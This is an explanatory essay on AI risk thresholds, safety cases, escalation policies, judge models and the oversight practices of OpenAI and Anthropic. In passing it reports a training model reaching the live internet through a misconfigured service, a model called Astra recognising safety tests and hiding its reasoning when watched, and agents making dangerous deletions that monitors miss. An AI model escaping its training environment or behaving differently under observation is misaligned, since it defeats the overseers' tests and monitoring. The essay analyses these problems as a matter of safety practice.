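A rule that compares expected savings with expected losses can also allow a serious risk of bankruptcy. Suppose an action saves a company $15,000 but has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, which would bankrupt it. The expected loss is $10,000, so the rule allows the action. After 100 such actions, the company would have saved at most $1.5 million and run about a 10% risk of bankruptcy. Its owners might reasonably refuse that risk, even though the rule allows each action.

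Nobody can find the right threshold for larger disasters by trial and error. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, wrote when he resigned that releasing systems to discover their problems "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with enough redundancy that one person's error cannot cause a catastrophe.

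The rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them. The user saves ten dollars' worth of time, while the colleague may lose weeks of work. A user who counted only their own losses would set L to zero and allow every deletion. Including the colleague's loss corrects the calculation, but she still hasn't agreed to the risk.

The same problem arises when AI companies' experiments damage other people's systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some expected interference if the damage stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. He calls damage with no upper limit "a very different situation". Having to pay compensation gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help much when money can't repair the loss or the company can't afford to pay.

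### When to escalate

Escalating an action is worthwhile when a person can provide information or a decision that the check cannot, and can do so before the harm occurs. Only the user can say whether the request covered the shared server, and only the colleague can say whether she still needs the branch. Sending both questions to whoever is on duty would delay the action and add little information.

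A judge model makes careful review practical. At 33 seconds per prompt, reviewing all 10,000 actions would take about 92 hours, while reviewing the 57 blocked ones would take half an hour. But a reviewer who sees only those 57 cannot catch the 3 dangerous actions the judge allowed. Spot checks would probably miss them too, since a random sample of 500 allowed actions has only about a 14% chance of including any of the 3. It makes more sense to send some kinds of action to the reviewer whatever the judge decides, such as deleting shared work that has no backup.

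An escalation policy also needs a default for when nobody can tell who is right. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts in training, the default is to pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

People can respond quickly and still be too late. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That left time to investigate while the run was still under way. But an agent can delete a branch in a second, and an alert that comes afterward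 helps only if someone can restore the branch.

### Making a safety case

Deciding whether an agent may delete branches all year requires more than checking one command. Engineers usually justify such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to Long (2026) in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, the designer usually starts by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary leaves out the archive, for example, nobody may be responsible for checking that the archive works.

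Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument for advanced AI. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. For the branches, an account with no permission to delete would support an argument from inability. If the agent can delete branches, the team might rely on controls and write a case like this one for the next 10,000 proposed deletions:

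| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 of the deletions are dangerous | A review of past logs | New users write vaguer requests |
| The judge misses at most 30% of these | Anthropic's 52 cases | This team's dangerous deletions are harder to recognise |
| At most 1% of restorations fail | 300 successful trial restorations | Someone shortens the time the archive keeps branches |

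If all three claims hold, at most 6 dangerous deletions run. Each costs $299 on average, including the occasional failed restoration. The total is about $1,800, and the team has to decide whether that is tolerable. If the archive stopped working altogether, the total would be about $120,000. Setting out the argument this way shows that the team should spend more effort protecting the archive than improving the judge.

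### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A safety case for a new AI model is much harder to make. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results and not others.) OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

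The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. Under the technical measures described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise tests, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The operational measures include searching for ways the plan could fail, getting approval from senior leaders, being able to roll back, and describing the residual risk. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

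Mowshowitz calls this a good aspirational list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A developer who records only successful violations cannot distinguish a model that rarely attempts them from one that attempts them often but is stopped by a single safeguard.

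By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and some of these may share a weakness. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that behaves differently under observation can weaken both the tests and the monitoring, so multiplying their miss rates as if they failed independently would make the system look safer than it is.

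### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes its own arguments about catastrophic risk in risk reports. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used the 186-page August 2026 edition to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

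The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters against biological weapons that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company had changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" a threat actor to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

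The filter gap is a failure of evidence, and regularly checking that the filters were on could have caught it. The new threshold is harder to assess. It may describe the danger more accurately, but a company that moves a limit as its models approach it gives people reason to suspect that it chose the limit to suit the result. An outside body could reduce that suspicion by approving such changes in advance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz urges it to request one next time.

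METR, an outside reviewer with access to some unpublished material, examined the previous report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That does not imply the risk is high, but a safety case has to provide the support for its own claims.

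### Who sets the limit and who has to prove it

The user can set the limit alone for local branches, but the team should agree beforehand on the limit for shared ones. When an agent can damage strangers' systems, neither the user nor the company can consent for everyone at risk, which is a reason for public rules.

AI companies currently set most of their limits themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders know the systems well, but they are also responsible for the cost of a delay, while outsiders would bear much of any harm. Rodriguez points out that the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

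Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the limit. Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That finding is a reason to wait if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if critics have to show that it is dangerous. The decision rule suggests putting the burden on whoever wants to act when the possible loss is large and irreversible, and relaxing it when mistakes are easy to undo. A leaked password is an exception, because waiting can do more harm than acting.

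Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can be relied on this heavily. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A review before deployment also comes too late to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model or the methods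 behind it. Westover would start with fixed legal restrictions, such as a six-month delay before companies may use new models for AI research, while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment. He acknowledges that waiting for convincing safety cases could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary get ahead, and a fixed restriction could do the same.

Independent assessors could at least reduce the companies' control over the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards alongside its own safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because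 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
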